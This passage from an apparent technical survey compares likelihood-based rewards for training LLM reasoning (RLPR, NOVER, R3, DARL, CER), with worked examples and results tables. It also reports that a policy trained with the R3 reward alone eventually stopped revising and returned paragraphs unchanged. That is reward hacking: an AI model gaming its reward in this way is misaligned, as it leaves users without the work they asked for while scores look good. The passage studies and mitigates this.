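Yet removing the baseline lowered RLPR's scores by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva. Since the subtraction cancels, the benefit must come from the clipping or from chance differences between training runs. Clipping may help through RLPR's filter, which drops questions whose rewards vary little within the group. If reasoning does no better than an immediate answer on a question, clipping gives every trace a reward of zero, and the filter then removes the question.

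Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) left such a baseline out of their method, *NOVER*, because they found that comparing traces within a group already had much the same effect. They score a trace by the perplexity of the reference, which is low when the average log-probability of its tokens is high, and adjust the score for the length of the trace. The raw values varied so much that training became unstable, so the reward depends only on how the traces rank. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, the top-ranked trace in the group gets 1 and the others get 0. On open-ended tasks, the reward falls in equal steps from the best trace to the worst.

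Ranking limits the effect of an extreme score, because a trace in last place gets the same reward however improbable it made the reference. It doesn't correct the order, so B still ranks above A. If only the top trace is rewarded, several equally correct traces can get nothing because another is closer to the reference's phrasing. On seven datasets that included stories, translation and long explanations, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.3%, against 38.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

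### Long answers and the logarithm

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared the main formulas under the same conditions. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and on two datasets with long answers (a collection of proofs and a set of general instructions). The table shows the Llama model's results. For the short answers, it gives accuracy both when the model always takes the most probable token and when it samples. For the proofs, it gives the length of the trace and the average log-probability per token of the reference, where higher is better.

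| Training reward | MATH, most probable answer | MATH, sampled answer | Proofs, log-probability | Proofs, trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 17.1% | 10.8% | −1.287 | 474 |
| Exact match | 42.7% | 41.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Probability (as in VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | −1.286 | 470 |
| Average probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | −1.116 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | −1.112 | 9 |
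| Average log-probability | 43.7% | 34.8% | −1.118 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | −1.113 | 5 |

They also tested JEPO, which takes the logarithm of the average probability over a group of traces. It did about as well as plain log-probability, and they saw no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

On short answers, all the rewards produced similar accuracy when the model gave its most probable answer. On proofs, the model learned nothing from the probability reward. If a better trace raised the average log-probability of a 200-token proof from −1.29 to −1.25, the proof would become about 3,000 times more likely, but the reward would still be practically zero. The training algorithm in these experiments did not divide by the standard deviation, which would have enlarged the difference. If the reward is the log-probability instead, the same improvement raises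 it from −258 to −250, which is easily large enough to learn from. The average probability also avoids the problem, because it adds the token probabilities instead of multiplying them.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues concluded that log-probability was the only reward that performed well in every setting. This holds when the model gives its most probable answer, but with sampled answers log-probability scored almost 7 points below the probability reward on MATH. Its advantage over the average-probability reward was tiny on proofs. The advantage was clearer in perplexity on mathematics, where log-probability scored 2.2 and average probability scored 3.0 (lower is better).

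For long answers, "performed well" means only that the results matched ordinary fine-tuning. The traces shrank to about nine tokens, including the formatting, so the model had practically stopped reasoning. Before training, the reference answer tended to have a higher log-probability after shorter traces, which pushed the policy towards brevity early on. A penalty for short traces kept them longer but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that JEPO did eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, with about ten times as much training.

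The study provides little evidence about how fairly each formula treats a correct answer worded differently from the reference. On the short answers, both the comparison reward and the final test used exact match, so "1.6" counted as wrong when the reference was "8/5". On the long answers, the study measured success by the probability of the reference text. The experiments therefore show which rewards can teach a model to reproduce its references, and a model that reasoned equally well but kept its own phrasing would have scored worse on every measure.

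In principle, the logarithm penalizes unusual wording more than the other formulas do, because its penalty has no limit. A token with a probability of 0.0001 lowers the log-probability by 9.2, but it lowers the average probability of a ten-token answer by at most 0.1.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

A single reward for a whole trace does not identify the part of the reasoning that helped. Some methods therefore divide the trace into steps, compute the log-probability of the reference after each one, and reward a step for the rise it produces. By the first section's identity, this gain has two parts:

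gain of a step = change in log P(C) + change in log wording share

The hypothetical example below uses the quantum physics question with the reference "No". In step 1, the policy outputs that identical experiments can have different outcomes. In step 2, it gives the conclusion, in a full sentence, that quantum physics is not deterministic. In step 3, it outputs that this is a yes-or-no question.

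| | P(C) | Wording share | Probability of "No" | Gain | From correctness | From wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | | | |
| After step 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.69 | +0.69 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −1.20 | +0.41 | −1.61 |
| After step 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | +1.61 | 0 | +1.61 |

Step 2 makes a correct answer much more likely, but its gain is negative because it leads the policy to answer in a sentence. Step 3 adds nothing to the physics, yet it has the largest gain. The three gains add up to 1.10, the logarithm of 0.45 ÷ 0.15. The two wording terms cancel over the whole trace, so a reward for the complete trace would have been accurate here, while the step rewards are badly wrong. Scoring by steps creates an error whenever the style changes partway through, even if it changes back.

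Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use such gains to shorten reasoning. They divide a trace into steps of about 350 tokens and reward each step only for raising the average log-probability of the reference above its highest earlier value:

step reward = max(0, current value − best earlier value)

In the example, step 1 earns 0.69, step 2 earns 0 and step 3 earns 0.41. Step 2 made the 0.41 improvement in correctness, but the rule credits it to step 3, when the wording share returns to its old level. If the trace had ended after step 2, no step would have received that credit.

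The method then subtracts the average step reward of the correct responses in the group, so a zero is not neutral either. If this were the only correct response, the average would be 0.37, which would put step 2 well below zero again.

The length penalty puts step 2 at a further disadvantage. It applies to correct responses longer than the group's median correct response, and the method divides it among the steps using their original gains, including negative ones. Each step's share is proportional to exp(−gain ÷ τ), where τ controls how unequal the shares are. With τ = 1, step 2 would receive 83% of the penalty, step 1 12% and step 3 5%.

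On five mathematics tests, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4% and shortened its responses from 9,775 tokens to 3,486. Spreading the penalty evenly over the steps gave the same accuracy with 4,676 tokens, so the gains helped identify text the model could omit. Mathematical answers vary little in wording, and the step rewards count only when the final answer is correct and carry less weight than correctness. The errors could matter more for answers in words. Li and colleagues found that only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5. For a one-token answer, a change in wording share by a factor of 1.65 produces a gain or loss of 0.5 without any change in correctness.

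*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a step one point if it raises the log-probability of the reference answer by any amount and contains a phrase of reflection, such as "wait" or "let me think". The total then passes through a function that levels off, so each extra point is worth less than the last. If all three steps in the example contained such a phrase, steps 1 and 3 would earn a point each and step 2 would earn none.

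Counting signs therefore takes at most one point from step 2, however far the log-probability falls. It also gives step 3, which changed only the phrasing, as much credit as step 1. Because the method compares each step with the one before it, a trace that drifts away from the reference's style and back again earns a point for every return. The levelling-off limits how much a policy could gain this way.

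OPERA is mainly used for creative writing, where many good texts differ from the reference in content, so a low likelihood reflects much more than wording. Average scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 18.5 to 41.0, though this gain includes the effect of earlier fine-tuning on 20,000 prepared traces.

### Baselines and groups that could cancel the wording

A baseline that changes with the trace can remove part of the wording term. *IG-Search* (2026) trains models that look up documents while they reason. It compares the reference answer's log-probability given the documents the model found with its average log-probability given random documents. If the model's own text is the same in both cases, any effect of that text on the wording share largely cancels. The documents can still shift the share, for instance by containing the reference's exact phrase.

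When a question has several accepted answers, *IG-Search* averages their log-probabilities. This is a poor substitute for the sum described in the previous section because it penalizes a policy for settling on one correct wording. Suppose trace A gives one accepted wording a probability of 0.88 and two others 0.01 each. It leads to an accepted answer 90% of the time, and its average log-probability is −3.1. Trace B gives the same three wordings probabilities of 0.15, 0.03 and 0.09. It leads to an accepted answer only 27% of the time but scores higher, at −2.6.

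P2S scores each step by how well it predicts the rest of a reference reasoning chain, not just the answer, and compares that with the score when the reasoning so far is masked. The policy writes this chain after seeing the reference answer, so the style should be closer to its own than another writer's would be. But a whole chain has many more places where wording can differ than a short answer does. Zhong and colleagues use these step rewards only when every response in a group has failed. Removing them lowered the DROP score from 70.7% to 68.4%.

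*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) rewards the drop in semantic entropy when new evidence arrives. It uses no fixed wordings, so a change of phrasing alone should rarely affect the reward.

But semantic entropy does not use the reference answer. If every wrong answer in the three-step example means "Yes", step 2 correctly earns a positive reward (+0.35) and step 3 correctly earns 0. However, step 1 earns −0.06 because it moves the policy from leaning towards the wrong answer to being almost evenly divided.

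## June 2025 to 2026: weighting the answer tokens that reasoning affects

RLPR's uniform average gives "the" as much weight as the word that carries the answer. This is a serious weakness when the reference is long, because the probability of most tokens barely changes with the reasoning. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving more weight to the tokens whose probability depends on the reasoning trace. A team from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, separate from TinyV's, first posted the paper in June 2025 and revised it in 2026.

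### How a few tokens get lost in the average

One of the tasks Xu and colleagues used was revising paragraphs of scientific papers in response to reviewers' comments, with references from ParaRev, a dataset of real revisions. For one paragraph, they sampled 16 outputs, each with a reasoning trace and a revised paragraph, and ranked them by hand. The log-probability of the reference revision after each trace correlated only weakly with their ranking. In one trace, the model correctly worked out that a section of the paper had moved and adjusted the paragraph to match. This trace scored lower than one in which the model gave up, because it made a single token, the section number "2", less probable.

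Only three tokens in that reference, "gives", "existing" and a full stop, varied clearly with the reasoning. Xu and colleagues call these reasoning-reflective tokens and put their share at about 2 to 3%. An average ParaRev reference has 258 tokens, so five to eight of them would reflect the reasoning.

They call the loss of this signal in the average "dilution" and derive rates of 1/√t and 1/t for it, where t is the length of the reference. A short calculation reproduces both rates. Suppose k tokens reflect the reasoning, and a good trace makes each of them more probable by δ than a bad trace does. In an average over t tokens, the gap between the traces is kδ/t. Dividing by the standard deviation would correct for a small gap alone, but the probabilities of the other tokens also vary slightly, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. If these variations are independent, they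 partly cancel, and the gap relative to the noise falls as 1/√t. If they move together, perhaps because one trace is more formal than another, they don't cancel, and the ratio falls as 1/t. For the same k, a reference of 250 tokens would give a signal 5 to 25 times weaker relative to the noise than one of 10 tokens.

Xu and colleagues also simulated dilution. They had to assume which tokens carry the signal, so the simulation can't show that the most variable tokens in real references are the ones that depend on the reasoning.

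A long reference can also inflate the reward for bad reasoning. In their example, the question is who scored a goal and the reference is "Lionel Messi". After a trace that fails to identify the scorer, "Lionel" is improbable, but once the program has supplied "Lionel", "Messi" is almost certain. The probability of "Messi" then counts for half of the average, although it doesn't reflect the quality of the reasoning.

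### From token probabilities to a reward

The 2026 version of the paper computes its Reasoning Reflection Reward, or R3, as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of reasoning traces for one question, 16 in the experiments.
2. As in RLPR, a program records the probability of every reference token after each trace.
3. For each token j, it computes σⱼ, the standard deviation of that token's probability across the traces.
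4. It gives the token a weight of exp(ωσⱼ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, so the weights add up to one. This function is a softmax, and ω controls how strongly it favours variable tokens.
5. It clips the probabilities, so that values below about 0.05 or above about 0.85 count as those limits.
6. It multiplies each clipped probability by the token's weight and adds up the results.

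With ω at zero and no clipping, the reward is the plain average.

In the next example, the reference is again "Quantum physics is not deterministic", but both traces lead the policy to answer in a full sentence, so they don't differ in style. Trace A reaches the right conclusion and trace B the wrong one, but trace B repeats the words of the question, which makes every token except "not" somewhat more probable. The probabilities are hypothetical, and ω is 2.

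| Token | After A | After B | σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| physics | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| is | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| not | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| deterministic | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Plain average | 0.732 | 0.740 | | |
| Weighted, without clipping | 0.739 | 0.686 | | |
| Weighted and clipped (R3) | 0.739 | 0.652 | | |

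The plain average ranks B first because its four small leads add up to slightly more than its one large deficit. Weighting raises the share of "not" in the average from 20% to 28%, which puts A ahead. Clipping widens the gap by cutting three of B's probabilities to 0.85. In this example, clipping alone would also have put A first.

R3's weighting is mild, so it reduces dilution in long answers but doesn't remove it. The standard deviation of a set of probabilities can't exceed 0.5, and Xu and colleagues set ω between 1 and 2. Unless σ is rescaled first, the most variable token therefore gets at most 2.7 times the weight of a token that never changes. In a 258-token reference, six highly variable tokens would together receive at most 6% of the weight, up from 2.3%.

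The 2025 version weighted log-probabilities instead of clipped probabilities. It also subtracted each token's log-probability after a masked trace, to remove the boost that "Messi" gets from following "Lionel". The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still gives this older formula. If the masked trace is the same for the whole group, the subtraction cancels out, like the fixed baselines discussed earlier. The weights reduce the influence of "Messi" more directly, because its probability hardly varies between traces.

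### Results on four kinds of task

Xu and colleagues tested the 2026 version on paragraph revisions, medical questions, legal contracts and numerical questions about company finances. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the first three and a 7-billion-parameter model for finance. For revisions and medicine, the table gives the win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. For contracts, it gives macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each answer category and averages those scores. For finance, it gives accuracy.

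| Reward | Revisions | Medicine | Contracts | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 54.3% | 52.3% | 78.2% | 66.8% |
| With clipping | 55.1% | 53.4% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| With clipping and weights (R3) | 57.8% | 54.2% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
| Average reference length | 258 tokens | 116 tokens | 1,204 tokens | 6 tokens |

The weights added 2.7 points on revisions, 0.8 on medicine, 1.4 on contracts and 0.4 on finance. The small gain on finance, where answers are six tokens long, fits the dilution account. It could also be chance, because even a test on all 8,281 questions in the finance dataset would have a sampling error of about half a point. Xu and colleagues chose ω separately for each dataset, so tuning may explain part of the gains on the other three.

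R3 also matched the best result of the average-probability reward in fewer training steps. It took 96 steps instead of 288 on revisions, 128 instead of 256 on medicine, 208 instead of 320 on contracts, and 320 instead of 384 on finance.

Average log-probability did worst among the unweighted formulas Xu and colleagues tried, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues had found log-probability the most dependable. The tests Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran mostly measured how well the model reproduced the reference, while Xu and colleagues had a judge compare the quality of whole answers on the two tasks with free-text answers.

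The teams agree that rewarding log-probability can make reasoning traces too short. In the 2025 experiments on revisions, a policy trained on the unweighted sum of log-probabilities soon wrote traces of fewer than 100 tokens. With the weights, the traces grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 2,500. With GPT-4o as the judge, the weighted version beat GPT-4o's own revisions 51.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for the best unweighted version and 43.8% for the untrained model. On finance, the weighted version scored 67.1%, compared with 63.0% for the unweighted version and 68.0% for a policy rewarded for numerically correct answers.

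### Rubric checks on whole groups

A policy can earn a high R3 score without doing the task. When Xu and colleagues trained on revisions with this reward alone, the policy eventually stopped revising and returned the paragraph unchanged. A reference revision usually keeps much of the original text, so a trace that plans no changes probably makes most of the reference's tokens easy to predict. If the policy hasn't yet found any useful edits, planning no changes is the safest way to get a high reward. Once all the traces in a group plan the same thing, no token's probability varies much between them, which leaves little basis for weighting some tokens more than others.

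R3 collapsed slightly earlier than the plain average in these runs. Xu and colleagues explain that the weights can magnify differences between responses when the rewards in a group are nearly equal.

Their remedy was a rubric for each question that lists what a good answer must do and the serious faults it must avoid. A judge model checks the responses against the rubric, and training skips the group if every response in it fails the basic criteria. The rubric doesn't otherwise affect the reward. A second filter drops questions on which the reasoning makes little difference to the most variable 10% of the reference tokens. The next table shows win rates against the untrained model.

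| Training signal | Revisions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score alone | 55.9% | 53.4% |
| R3 alone | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Rubric score and R3, averaged | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| R3 with the variation filter | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| R3 with the filter and rubric checks on groups | 63.7% | 57.6% |

Averaging the rubric score with R3 gave worse results than either signal alone, and on the revision task the policy again stopped making changes. When every paragraph in a group is unchanged, small differences in their scores still provide a training signal, which skipping the group removes.

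The rubrics require a judge model, which likelihood rewards were meant to make unnecessary. In the comparison above, GPT-5 wrote the rubrics from the question and the reference, and GPT-4o applied them. This judge can recognize a good answer that is worded differently from the reference, but its scores only determine whether the group is used. R3 alone ranks the traces in a group that passes, so the rubrics can't help a sound trace that R3 ranks below a worse one because of its wording.

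### When the variable token is a matter of wording

Clipping removes one kind of wording error. Suppose no trace in a group leads the policy to begin with "Quantum", and the word's probability ranges from 0.001 to 0.04 across the traces. R3 counts all these values as 0.05, so the word doesn't affect how the traces compare.

Errors that affect only some of the traces are harder to remove. A trace that happens to use the reference's vocabulary makes those words more probable than an equally good trace in other words does. This difference raises σ, so R3 gives those words more weight, as it would if they depended on the reasoning.

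In the first section's five-token example, "Quantum" had a probability of 0.10 after the sound trace and 0.80 after the unsound one, while "not" had 0.90 and 0.10. With ω at 2, "Quantum" receives 28% of the weight and "not" 31%, although only "not" separates right from wrong. R3 still scores the sound trace higher, by 0.64 to 0.61, but so does the plain average. If the sound trace instead uses the word "random" and this lowers the probability of "deterministic" from 0.90 to 0.40, the unsound trace scores higher under both the plain average (0.75 to 0.67) and R3 (0.63 to 0.56), because the wording differences at "Quantum" and "deterministic" outweigh the difference at "not".

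The same doubt applies to the three tokens in the paragraph-revision case, which Xu and colleagues judged important on inspection. The token "gives" may well have been probable only after traces that planned the right change. But a trace that planned the same change with "presents" or "provides" would have made "gives" less probable, which would also have raised its σ.

No experiment in the paper separates tokens that vary with the reasoning from tokens that vary with its vocabulary, but several provide indirect evidence. Xu and colleagues used ROUGE-L to measure how closely the trained models' answers resembled the references. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

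| Model | Revisions | Medicine | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.4% | 18.5% | 38.1% |
| Trained with R3, filter and rubric checks | 61.7% | 22.1% | 46.2% |
| Trained to share words with the reference | 77.2% | 26.9% | 76.4% |

The similarity rose by only 4 to 8 points, so the policy did not improve mainly by copying the references' phrasing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the references, which teaches the model to reproduce them directly, won only 43.1% of the comparisons on revisions and 49.7% on medicine, which also suggests that copying was not the main cause. However, both results concern the answers after training. Xu and colleagues applied the updates only to tokens in the reasoning trace, so the final answers could keep their own style even if the reward had often preferred traces with more familiar vocabulary.

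They also replaced the original references with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The win rate fell from 63.7% to 57.4% on revisions and from 57.6% to 55.1% on medicine. A change of style could have caused some of the drop, but the new references were also fairly weak, beating the untrained model's answers only 58.9% of the time on revisions and 56.5% on medicine.

A more direct test would reword a trace without changing its reasoning and measure which reference tokens change in probability. A token would be a poor guide to reasoning quality if rewording changed its probability as much as switching between good and bad reasoning does. Xu and colleagues list relying on a single reference as a limitation, and Yang and colleagues note that one target may cover only some acceptable answers.

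*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) keeps separate scores for style and content. A language model writes short programs that check measurable features of the reference, such as its length and formatting, and gives each feature a weight. A developer can see how much these features contribute to the reward and reduce their influence, which R3 doesn't allow. But checks of length and formatting don't account for synonyms, so word choice is still judged mostly by the content score.

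### Weights from the probability without reasoning

R3 must compare several traces before it can weight a token. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights beforehand, using the probability p of each reference token after an empty trace. One version weights a token by 1/p and another by −log p, so both give more weight to tokens that are hard to predict without reasoning. The probabilities come from a copy of the policy that stays frozen while a batch is scored and is then updated, so the weights change as the policy learns.

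Wang and colleagues trained three models on 200,000 general questions and instructions, with reference answers averaging more than 400 tokens. They ran the earlier methods themselves on the same data. The table gives average scores on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

| Training | Llama, 3 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
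| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Probability (as in VeriFree) | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| Average probability (as in RLPR) | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| Geometric mean | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| Weights of 1/p | 38.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Weights of −log p | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

Both sets of weights beat the plain average on every model, but the geometric mean, which has no such weights, did best on Mistral and came close on the larger Llama. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding a failure of the plain average. Training with the plain average soon produced short, repetitive traces on the two Llama models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to easy tokens, which can keep the average high even when the trace contributes nothing. The weights did have the intended effect on hard tokens. With the 1/p weights, the probability of the tokens the fine-tuned model was most uncertain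 about rose by up to 15% relative to that model, while the plain average and the geometric mean brought almost no improvement.

A token can be hard to predict because it depends on reasoning or because the policy would have used another word. Both kinds of token are improbable after an empty trace, and both get a high weight. In the quantum physics example, suppose that without reasoning "not" has a probability of 0.40 and "Quantum" has a probability of 0.10 because the policy usually answers "No". The other three tokens keep the high probabilities they had after both traces.

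| Formula | Weight of "Quantum" | Weight of "not" | Sound trace | Unsound trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/p | 10 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| −log p | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 2.10 |

Both formulas score the unsound trace higher, although the plain average and R3 rank this pair correctly. The error comes from giving the opening word several times the weight of the word that decides the answer. The 1/p version is especially sensitive to changes on very rare words. A rise from 0.001 to 0.003 on an unusual synonym adds as much reward as a rise from 0.3 to 0.9 on the decisive word. The change on the synonym would add nothing under R3, because both values are below its lower limit.

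An example from Wang and colleagues shows how much the form of an answer can matter. The question asks when Louis Braille died, and the reference is "1852". The fine-tuned model, which doesn't reason, gave the reference a probability of 0.31. The model trained with the average probability wrote a trace proposing the output "March 6, 1852", which has the right year but the wrong day, and then gave the reference a probability of only 0.04. The model trained with the geometric mean wrote in its trace that Braille died in 1852, and gave the reference 0.14. The model trained with weights of 1/p wrote the correct full date in its trace and gave the reference 0.50. Wang and colleagues interpret the last figure as greater confidence in the answer. But all three traces name 1852, so some of the difference between 0.04 and 0.50 probably reflects how readily each model answers with a year alone.

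## Early 2026: giving credit to the model's own wordings

Likelihood rewards such as VeriFree and RLPR ignore the answer the model writes, even if it is a perfect rewording of the reference. Two methods from early 2026 also compute the probability of the model's answer and aim to recognize a correct rewording without a judge model.

### A bonus for answers nearly as probable as the reference

DARL, first posted in January 2026, adds a bonus to RLPR's reward. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, start from the worry that RLPR teaches a policy to reproduce the references and nothing else. (They work at Xiamen University and the video company Kuaishou, and are not the team behind *From Accuracy to Robustness*.) Let r(y) be the average token probability of an answer y after the trace. The method computes how far the model's own answer y falls short of the reference y*:

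Δr = max(0, r(y*) − r(y))

The reward is then

α × r(y*) + β × Δr, if Δr is at most r(y*) ÷ γ

α × r(y*), if Δr is larger

The weights α and β sum to one, and γ sets how large a shortfall the method tolerates. This limit grows with r(y*), so the policy gets more freedom when it is already likely to write the reference answer.

The premise is that two answers with similar, fairly high probabilities after the same trace probably agree. If the trace makes the reference answer likely, the reasoning has evidently reached that answer, so whatever the model wrote instead is likely to be the same answer in different words.

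Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a chemistry question whose reference answer is "0.00837 M". The fourth column below gives the reward when α and β are both 0.5, as in their illustration, and the limit is wide enough to allow the bonus. The last column uses the settings from their main experiments, β = 0.01 and γ = 10.

| Model's answer | r(y*) | r(y) | Reward in the illustration | Reward with the actual settings |
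|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00837 M | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.396 |
| 8.37 × 10⁻³ M | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.220 | 0.297 |
| 0.006426 M (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

In the illustration, the answer in scientific notation overtakes the exact match. The paper prints 0.230 for this answer because it adds half of 0.16 instead of half of the shortfall, 0.14. With the actual settings, the limit is 0.30 ÷ 10 = 0.03, so the same answer gets no bonus and stays well behind the exact match.

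The bonus is also tiny when it does apply. With β at 0.01 and γ at 10, it cannot exceed about a thousandth of the rest of the reward, so it can decide the ranking only when the traces in a group make the reference almost equally probable. In that case, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the bonus. If eight responses have identical rewards except for a bonus on one, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6, however small the bonus is.

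### What similar probabilities can mean

Two answers can have similar probabilities because they mean the same thing or because the model is uncertain which is right. Suppose the reference answer to a quantum physics question is "No", and after a muddled reasoning trace the model gives "No" a probability of 0.50 and "Yes" 0.45. If the model writes "Yes", the shortfall is 0.05, exactly the limit, so the wrong answer earns the full bonus. If it writes "No" after the same trace, it earns no bonus, because an answer identical to the reference has no shortfall. DARL applies the update to the whole response, including the answer, so in this case the bonus favours "Yes" over "No".

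In the typical case of under-reward, a sound trace leads to a different wording from the reference, and such a trace often gets no increase in reward. In the first section's example, trace A gives "No" a probability of 0.09, while the policy writes "Quantum physics is not deterministic." with a probability of 0.60. Since that answer has five words, their average probability is at least 0.90. The written answer is far more probable than the reference, so Δr is zero and the trace keeps its low reward.

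The bonus therefore favours answers that are slightly less probable than the reference. With r(y*) at 0.60, an answer at 0.55 earns a bonus of 0.05β and one at 0.54 earns 0.06β, but one at 0.53 earns nothing. This may keep a policy from settling on the reference's exact words, as Huang and colleagues intended, but it doesn't correct the ranking of a trace whose usual wording differs from the reference.

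### Reworded references after training

Huang and colleagues also measured how training changes the probability of other correct wordings, which earlier work on these rewards had left open. They prompted the language model DeepSeek-V3 to reword each reference answer in General-Reasoner's training set three ways, without adding or removing anything. After duplicates were deleted, people checked a random sample of 2,000 rewordings and accepted every one.

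With no mistakes in 2,000 rewordings, the true error rate is very probably below 0.15%, provided the checkers were strict. At that rate, a list of ten accepted wordings would have at most about a 1.5% chance of containing a mistake, compared with 40% at the 5% error rate assumed earlier. This is encouraging for summing over such a list. The low error rate is also a little surprising, because the prompt contained only the answer and not the question. However, Huang and colleagues used the rewordings only for measurement, not for training.

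At each stage of training, Huang and colleagues generated eight responses per question, replaced the answer in each with the reference or a rewording, and averaged the log-probabilities. The policy trained with DARL gave higher averages than the one trained with RLPR to both the references and the rewordings. They conclude that DARL makes a policy more likely to use other correct wordings.

The result could also have occurred because a policy that reasons better puts more probability on the whole equivalence class, which raises the reference and its rewordings together without changing each wording's share. The shares changed only if the rewordings became more probable relative to the reference, and the paper describes only the comparison between the two policies.

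An average of log-probabilities also depends heavily on wordings that the policy would almost never use. Suppose three rewordings have log-probabilities of −2, −20 and −20, for an average of −14. Raising the last two to −15 lifts the average to about −10.7, but the total probability stays at about 0.135. Adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm would avoid this.

The paper's sample responses differ in style. On the chemistry question, the policy trained with RLPR answered "0.00837 M", exactly like the reference, and the one trained with DARL answered "8.37 × 10⁻³ M". On a question about a photon's wavelength, where the reference was "154.55 nm", RLPR's policy answered "155 nm" and DARL's answered "1.55e-7 m". Both policies reasoned correctly on both questions. Two chosen examples can't show how common this difference is, but they are consistent with the idea that the policy trained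 with DARL follows the reference's form less closely.

### How much of DARL's gain comes from the bonus

The main experiments trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the same roughly 77,000 questions as RLPR. Language models graded the answers, so a correct answer could count even if its wording differed from the reference.

| Training reward | Average of six reasoning tests | Average of seven tests of logic, programming and writing |
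|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.7 | 18.1 |
| Rule checker | 48.8 | 35.9 |
| VeriFree | 45.5 | 43.6 |
| RLPR | 50.0 | 37.0 |
| DARL | 51.3 | 46.5 |

Most of the 1.3-point gain on reasoning comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 16.3 to 23.3. The other five tests gained about 0.2 points each on average. AIME answers are whole numbers, which leave almost no room for rewording. The competition also has only 30 problems, so seven points amount to about two problems. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to more varied reasoning. That is plausible, but it would mean that rewarding varied wording helps indirectly.

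The comparison with RLPR may not be like for like either. Several of the RLPR scores are identical to those Yu and colleagues published earlier, so the table probably compares a new training run with an old one. Gupta and Joshi warn that the same method can score differently in papers that use different graders.

The 9.5-point gain on the other seven tests is large, and one of the paper's experiments partly explains it. Huang and colleagues repeated the training with β set to zero, which turns DARL's formula into RLPR's.

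| Training | English logic puzzles | HumanEval+ (programming) | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR, from the main comparison | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| DARL without the bonus | 42.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 59.2 |
| DARL | 43.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 62.6 |

The first two rows use the same reward, so their scores should be similar, but they differ by 6.4 points on average. Something else in the training or the grading must have changed. The bonus accounts for only the remaining 3.4 points, about a third of the total difference on these tests.

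Even that smaller gain is uncertain. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, and the bonus raised the number solved from 111 to 120. With β at 0.05, the number solved was again 111. But every version with a bonus had a higher average than the run without one, ranging from 60.2 to 63.4. The bonus may help a little, or the single run without it may have scored low by chance. Adding the bonus to VeriFree raised the average on the seven tests from 43.6 to 44.8.

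Results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model suggest that variety could matter more in writing tasks. Training with RLPR lowered the model's WritingBench score from 66.3 to 53.5, while DARL raised it to 71.6. Like OPERA's results on creative writing, these scores provide little evidence about equivalent answers, and the team didn't report a Llama run without the bonus. The figures for General-Reasoner's judge on these tests are unusable because five of the seven match the untrained Llama model's scores to the decimal, probably through a copying error.

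### From the answer back to the traces

In March 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Fudan University proposed a different use of the model's answer. Their Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) measures how probable the reference is across all the traces that could have led the policy to its own answer. If the policy tends to write "Quantum physics is not deterministic." after the same kinds of reasoning that lead it to write "No", the sentence should earn credit even though it doesn't match the reference.

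The calculation has three steps. Bayes' rule first gives the probability that an answer y came from a particular trace z:

π(z|x,y) = π(z|x) × π(y|x,z) ÷ π(y|x)

A trace counts for more if the policy often writes it and if y is a likely answer after it. The reward is the average probability of the reference over these traces:

ρ(y) = Σ π(z|x,y) × π(y*|x,z), summed over all possible traces z

Nobody can add up all possible traces, so the program uses M traces sampled from the policy. Frequent traces turn up more often in the sample, which takes care of π(z|x). The estimate is a weighted average of the reference's probability after each sampled trace, with the probability of the model's own answer as the weight:

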